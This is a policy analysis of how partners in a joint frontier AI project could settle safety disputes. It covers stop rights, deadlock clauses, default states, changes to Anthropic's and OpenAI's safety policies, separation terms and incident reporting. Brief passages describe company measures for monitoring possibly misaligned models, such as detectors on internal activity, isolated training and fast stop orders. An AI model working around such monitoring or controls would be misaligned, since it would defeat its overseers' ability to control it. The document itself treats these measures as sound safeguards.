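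The objection is a good reason to protect dissent, but a weak one for letting a partner release a dangerous model alone. Ellsberg disclosed information rather than launching a product that others thought could kill people. A contract can forbid either partner from releasing the model without the other's agreement while leaving both free to warn a regulator. Bostrom and colleagues' model also leaves out companies' commercial interests, and a partner with more to gain from a release won't become cautious just because it knows about the curse.

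### Can a partner abuse a stop right?

A stop right guards against a careless partner. Under a lead-party rule, the other partner may see that the lead has misread a test but be unable to prevent the release. If the other partner can halt the release, both must again approve it, with the same low rate of dangerous releases and high rate of blocked safe models. Those rates assume honest mistakes, but a partner might also stop a launch because it wants a larger share of the revenue or has a competing product almost ready.

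Drug companies have used safety objections in this way. In the United States, anyone can file a "citizen petition" asking the FDA to act on a safety concern, and makers of brand-name drugs have filed many against cheaper generic versions. According to *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (2017), delaying a generic by a few months can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* reports that ViroPharma made 24 such filings about one drug. Mylan objected to a rival of its EpiPen more than four years after it had probably seen the rival's detailed specifications.

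By September 2023, the FDA had resolved 265 petitions under a 2007 law covering objections to rival drugs awaiting approval. FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* records that it denied 71%, granted 4% and partly granted 22%. Companies withdrew the rest. About a quarter therefore succeeded at least in part, and some of the denied petitions may have been honest too. Abolishing the petitions would have lost some useful objections along with the abusive ones.

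Congress first tried to screen out the abuse by letting the FDA dismiss a petition quickly if its main purpose was delay and it raised no valid issue on its face. As of early 2018 the FDA had never used this power. The agency couldn't infer a company's motive from a scientific document, and it risked dismissing a petition about a real danger. AI partners would have the same difficulty with a clause that banned stops made "in bad faith", so they need conditions they can check.

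The partners can require the objector to state the threshold at issue, the test, the model version and the result, so that the other partner can repeat the test. But many of the petitions against generic drugs contained detailed scientific analysis, so a well-funded company can usually produce plausible evidence. A high standard of evidence would also exclude early warnings, which may consist of one alarming transcript. The partners could let a single transcript justify a pause of a week and require a repeated result for anything longer.

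Time limits make delay less profitable. *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* proposes that companies object within a year of learning of a problem, with exceptions for unusual cases. Partners in a joint AI project would need a limit of days. A partner that objects late should face a penalty, perhaps a payment, but the lateness shouldn't force the release of a dangerous model. Deadlines also put pressure on reviewers. The FDA has 150 days to answer each petition, and says it has met this limit partly by taking staff from other work, including other petitions.

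Outside review helps most when neither partner trusts the other's motives. European privacy regulators combine outside review with the first two remedies. A lead authority drafts a decision about a company that operates in several countries, and the other authorities have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection" (European Data Protection Board [EDPB], 2020). The authorities aim to agree, and often do so early. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the EDPB must issue a binding decision (EDPB, 2021).

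This system leaves most of the work with one authority but prevents it from ignoring the others. It has also been slow. Matheson's *New era for cross border GDPR enforcement* describes criticism of the delays and new deadlines for cases that begin after 2 April 2027. An AI partnership that copied the procedure would need to choose its reviewer and give it access to the model before any dispute began.

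The threat of exposure may also discourage abuse. In 2019 the FDA announced that it would name petitions filed mainly to cause delay and refer them to the Federal Trade Commission. It received only four petitions against rival drugs awaiting approval in the 2023 fiscal year, and thinks the announcement may have contributed to the drop in petitions. AI partners could let the reviewer order a partner to cover the cost of a stop it called without a reasonable basis. But if a partner also had to pay for an honest mistake, it might keep quiet about a real danger.

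### Deadlock clauses and the default state

A deadlock clause sets out how partners end a dispute that their ordinary procedure can't settle. The most common first step is to refer the dispute to senior executives, who may trade a safety concern for money or a later favour. A casting vote is faster, but it gives one partner the final word on every tie, so the board in effect follows a lead-party rule.

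In expert determination, a specialist answers a defined technical question, such as whether a test shows that the model helps a novice make a known biological weapon. This suits disputes about evidence, but it works less well when the partners accept the same result and disagree about how much risk the public should bear, since technical skill doesn't settle that question.

Final-offer arbitration, which American baseball uses for players' salaries, makes each side submit one proposal. The arbitrator must choose one of them unchanged, so both sides have a reason to be moderate. One organisation might propose giving access only to vetted laboratories, while the other might propose public access with a filter on biology questions. The method works badly if both proposals are unsafe, so the contract should let the arbitrator reject both.

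A buy-out settles the dispute by ending the partnership. In one version, a partner names a price for half of the venture, and the other must buy or sell at that price. This can be fair to both owners but dangerous for everyone else. Bostrom and colleagues compare the unilateralist's curse to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value the most. The partner that thinks the model is safe will usually value it more, so it buys the model and releases it. If the partners' errors are independent, 19% of dangerous models get released, the same as when either partner can approve a release.

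The default can matter more than any of these clauses. Suppose the two partners have equal votes on a board. If a model stays unreleased until the board approves it, either partner can block it, and 1% of dangerous models get out. If the model is released on schedule unless the board votes to stop it, either partner can ensure the release by not voting to stop it, and 19% of dangerous models get out. The board has the same members, votes and evidence in both cases.

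The default also affects how hard each side bargains. A partner that benefits from it has no reason to compromise, because it can wait. If an arbitrator needs 90 days to decide and the model's weights are public on the first day, the decision will come too late to prevent the release.

The FDA doesn't delay approval of a generic drug because of a petition unless it finds that a delay is necessary to protect public health. That default is reasonable because the FDA does its own review of the drug before approving it. Two organisations working on a joint AI project usually have no regulator doing such a review, so they have more reason to pause while they investigate an objection.

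The partners can set different defaults for different stages. Before release, they can withhold the model from customers. After release, they can block only the disputed use, such as detailed questions about viruses, and keep the rest of the service running. They can also agree that neither receives a full copy of the weights during a dispute. Pausing a training run is expensive because it leaves computers idle, but the partners can usually resume from a saved copy.

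Partners can agree on defaults more easily before anyone knows who will benefit. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that companies' policies specify what triggers a response but not how companies would coordinate one. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies file "if-then" plans for possible emergencies. Two partners could do the same privately before testing starts, each writing down what it would do if the model scored above or below a threshold.

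### One disputed model under all five rules

Suppose Company A and Company B have trained a model together and plan to release it in a week. Their policies use the same words: a model is "high" for biological risk if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon, and a high model needs strong safeguards before release. Company A turned off the model's refusals and gave volunteers two weeks to plan laboratory work with a harmless substitute organism. They planned the work much better than volunteers without the model, and Company A rated the model high. Company B left the refusals on, tested the model with written questions for a day, and rated it below high. The safeguards Company A wants would take six weeks to build.

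**The stricter rule** may not help, because the companies disagree about the facts and neither policy is stricter. If the contract only requires them to follow the more demanding policy, Company B can argue that it already does. If the contract instead treats a model as high whenever either partner's tests rate it high, Company A's rating applies and the launch waits six weeks. Company B then bears half the cost of any false alarm.

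**A lead-party rule** gives an immediate answer, but the answer depends on who leads. If Company A leads, the partners build the safeguards. If Company B leads, they release the model next week, and Company A takes part in a release that its own policy forbids. Company A may also be breaking the law if California requires it to follow that policy.

**Division by task** works if the contract gives biological testing to Company A and obliges Company B to accept the rating. If Company B has that task instead, it could dismiss Company A's two-week study as outside Company A's responsibilities, even though the study is the better evidence. The partners could avoid this by requiring the company in charge of a task to respond to any serious result from the other.

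**A joint safety board** with equal votes would probably split. If a tie means a pause, Company B has a reason to examine Company A's study, since it can't launch until Company A agrees. It might also offer Company A a larger share of the revenue to change its vote. If a tie means release, Company A has seven days to persuade a partner that loses nothing by refusing. Either way, the board could ask both teams to repeat the longer test with the refusals off, which would show whether the methods caused the disagreement.

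**An outside expert** appointed to decide the dispute could read both sets of transcripts and see that the companies had tested the model under different conditions. If the policies define "high" by the model's underlying ability, the expert should rely on Company A's test, which had the refusals off, and rate the model high. Company B's test still bears on whether the existing filters are strong enough, but a day of written questions is weak evidence that nobody can get around them. The expert can rule on the safeguards only if the contract covers them as well as the rating. Otherwise the companies could accept the high rating and start a second dispute over whether they need all six weeks.

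## What happens when a partner changes its policy or leaves?

A decision rule is only as stable as the policies it refers to, and safety policies often change during a joint project. Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of which took effect after mid-February 2026, according to the list on its website. Biogen and Elan's partnership, by comparison, lasted 13 years, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs until 2032.

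### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed in its first policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

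Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the two can differ widely. For a model that could greatly accelerate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't cause a catastrophe with the model or its stolen weights. Its own plan includes ambitious security research and detailed records of its AI development, but Anthropic doesn't guarantee that it will meet the standard it recommends.

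Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

This is a serious argument, but accepting it means dropping the pledge when it would have mattered most, because a company hardly needs a promise to pause when its competitors are pausing too. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that standards could weaken across the industry if companies measured their risk against their competitors'. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

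Anthropic retained two promises to delay models, but both depend on competitors. It will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. The second promise no longer applies if even one of these competitors lacks strong safety measures. That competitor could be Anthropic's partner, if the partner builds its own models.

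Other parts of the policy became more demanding. Anthropic must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk, Anthropic must get an external review. If the company justifies going ahead largely by citing the risks from other developers' models, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

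*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive called the company's new steps "voluntary and unilateral" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The July version of the policy was still current, so a partner that had relied on it to predict Anthropic's next move could have lost a planned December launch.

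### OpenAI tightens its practice before its policy

OpenAI made its last full revision of the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The main changes in the two companies' revisions were:

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped or weakened | Persuasion is no longer a tracked risk; nuclear and radiological weapons become a research subject without thresholds | The pledge to pause |
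| Added or strengthened | AI self-improvement becomes a category of its own; more attention to misaligned models used inside the company | Regular risk reports, some with external review; public safety goals |
| Conditional on competitors | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones | Anthropic will delay a highly capable model only in certain competitive situations |

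OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and needed solutions from society as a whole. It moved nuclear weapons because nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the AI safety writer Zach Stein-Perlman welcomed the framework's attention to misaligned models but thought it "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI hadn't specified how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

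OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that lower safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions make the exception harder to abuse, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

OpenAI also expected to update the framework again before any model reached its Critical threshold, but it had not done so by 7 August 2026, when it determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. The April 2025 version was still in force, and it required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the pause was the first time the company had halted any of its development over safety.

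The halt was partial. For two weeks, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold and stopped many of Astra's training and testing jobs. But OpenAI continued some of Astra's training under its strictest security rules. This complied with the framework only if those rules were good enough for a Critical model, which the framework leaves OpenAI to judge. A partner that expected a complete stop would therefore have had little basis for a complaint.

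The company then announced stricter practices one at a time. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a frontier model's safety before continuing its reinforcement learning, and said the company was still working on a framework to codify such practices. In November, OpenAI described safeguards for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models without internet access and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A contract that required a partner to follow the April 2025 framework wouldn't necessarily require any of these practices.

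### How often do companies weaken their commitments?

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 51%.

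They found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. They also point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat unless the company publishes a list of its changes and the reasons for them. OpenAI and Anthropic both published such lists with the revisions described here, so outsiders can criticise their reasons.

The scores measure companies' written promises, not their conduct, and another team might have weighted the criteria differently. The study appeared in 2025, before Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, so the company's score doesn't reflect that change. Partners may find it more useful to know that most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pauses. A company can therefore become less strict without changing its policy, even if a contract fixes the policy's text.

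California law gives partners some information about changes, but no control over them. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can weaken the framework without anyone's consent, as long as the new version still covers the subjects the law requires. Anthropic's SB 53 framework is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the company could revise the voluntary policy without necessarily triggering the publication requirement.

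Anthropic promises to publish each new version of the voluntary policy on or before the day it takes effect, so a partner could learn of a change only that same day. Partners who want advance notice need to put it in the contract. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy, but version 3.0 doesn't require existing contracts to be reviewed again when the policy changes.

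### Freeze the policy, follow it or set a minimum?

Partners can freeze both policies as they stood at signing, follow each company's current version, or fix a minimum that neither may go below.

| Clause | One partner discovers a new danger | One partner wants to relax under commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at signing | Neither has to add a safeguard unless both amend the contract | Neither can relax the project's rules alone |
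| Follow the current version | A new safeguard applies as soon as the partner adopts it | A relaxation applies just as quickly |
| Fixed minimum | Either may do more, but the other doesn't have to | Neither can go below the minimum, but either can drop anything above it |

Suppose Anthropic and another company had signed a three-year contract in January 2026. If they had frozen Anthropic's policy as it stood at signing, the pause pledge would have applied to their joint model until January 2029, even after Anthropic dropped it for its other models. If they had followed the current version of the policy, they would have lost the pledge within eight weeks and had to adapt to four more revisions by July. If they had made the pledge part of a fixed minimum, they would have kept it and could still have used the new risk reports.

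Freezing the policy version works badly when a new danger appears. A project that had adopted OpenAI's April 2025 framework wouldn't have had to add the isolation and monitoring rules that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face break-in. Following the current version would bring in such rules, but the partner would have to pay for them. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. A joint project that budgeted $50 million for running the model would need roughly another $10 million, and the contract should specify who pays.

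A minimum protects against both problems better than the other clauses, but the partners may disagree about whether a revision goes below it. Anthropic gave up a promise to pause and added external reviews. People could call the revised policy stricter or weaker overall, depending on how much weight they give each change. The partners can avoid this argument by listing each protection separately, so that strengthening one doesn't make up for weakening another. But a detailed list can become outdated. Anthropic abandoned fixed lists of controls for future models because it found them "overly rigid". The contract could let a partner replace a listed safeguard if an outside expert agrees that the new one protects at least as well.

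The minimum also needs a procedure for dangers that nobody listed. A right to stop work can cover the days after one is discovered, but the partners then have to agree on a permanent safeguard. They also have to decide whether a competitor's conduct may ever lower the minimum. If it may, a release by a company outside the project could weaken the safeguards on their model.

Some AI contracts already use versions of these clauses. OpenAI says its agreement with the Pentagon applies the relevant laws and department policies as they stood at signing, even if they later change. Meta's licence for Llama 3, a model whose weights anyone can download, incorporates Meta's acceptable use policy through a web link. The policy refers users to that link for "the most recent copy". This seems to require users to follow the current version, but the licence doesn't state whether a later change binds someone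 who has already accepted it.

### Who keeps the model after a separation?

Partners who separate usually can't divide a trained model the way they divide money or equipment, because training mixes both partners' contributions into the same weights. One exception is fine-tuning stored as an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights used alongside the original ones. The developer of the base model can then keep it, and the other partner can keep the adapter, which is of little use without the base model. Otherwise, one partner keeps the model, both keep copies, or both delete it.

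If Meta ends the Llama 3 licence because a user has broken its terms, the user must delete the model and stop using it. The clauses on warranties, liability and governing law still apply after that, but the limits on use don't, presumably because nobody should still be using the model. If a partner in a joint project keeps its copy of the model, the limits on use, fine-tuning and release need to last as long as the copy does. In public summaries of their contracts, Microsoft and OpenAI gave an end date for Microsoft's licence but didn't say what Microsoft must do with its copies afterwards or which safety limits would still apply.

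Deletion is also hard to verify, because an auditor who inspects a former partner's servers can't rule out a copy somewhere else. The partners avoid most of this problem if neither receives a full copy.

Leaving is the stricter partner's strongest form of protest, but it can also end that partner's influence over the model. If it leaves because the other company wants to release too early, and its policy applied only during the partnership, the remaining company can drop the disputed safeguard the next day. The contract can prevent this by letting a company keep the weights only if it follows the agreed limits. It also has to require that anyone who later buys or receives the weights accept the same limits, since a contract normally binds only the companies that signed it.

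### Who watches the model and reports accidents?

The company that runs the model is in the best position to monitor it, and some monitoring can't be done by anyone else. For example, OpenAI's new system begins with detectors that examine a model's internal activity at every step as it writes. A former partner can't run them if it can only send questions to the model.

A partner that leaves a project may keep some legal duties even after another partner takes over running the model. California's law depends on who trained the model, so a company that did enough of the training may remain its frontier developer after leaving. In the EU, a departing partner that put the model on the market under its own name may still have to report serious incidents as its provider, including those that only its former partner can see.

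The companies could copy the drug industry's safety data agreements and keep exchanging incident reports after they separate. The company running the model would pass on each serious report within a day or two and keep its logs for an agreed period. The company that left would hand over its tests and the transcripts behind its ratings, because the remaining partner may not have the staff to recreate them. It should also report any flaw it later finds in its own models that the joint model might share. None of the AI contracts whose terms companies have made public is known to include such an arrangement.

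### OpenAI's promise to join a rival

The "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter commits OpenAI to entering a joint project whose rules nobody has written. As published in April 2018, the clause covers only a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements". OpenAI can rewrite the charter, as it has rewritten its other policies, so a rival hoping to rely on the promise would first have to check which version was in force.

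The 2018 text doesn't settle who judges whether the rival is safety-conscious, or whose safety policy applies once OpenAI's staff start helping. The word "assisting" suggests the rival would lead, but OpenAI might reasonably refuse to contribute researchers or computing power to a project that ignored its thresholds.

Suppose the rival were Anthropic, under version 3.0 of its policy, with a new model that could do AI research without human help. If OpenAI stopped competing, Anthropic might gain a clear lead, and would then have to delay the model until it could show that catastrophic risk was contained. But if Google were close behind, that promise wouldn't apply, and Anthropic could decide to continue. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's researchers could therefore end up helping Anthropic train a model that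 OpenAI would have had to stop training itself.
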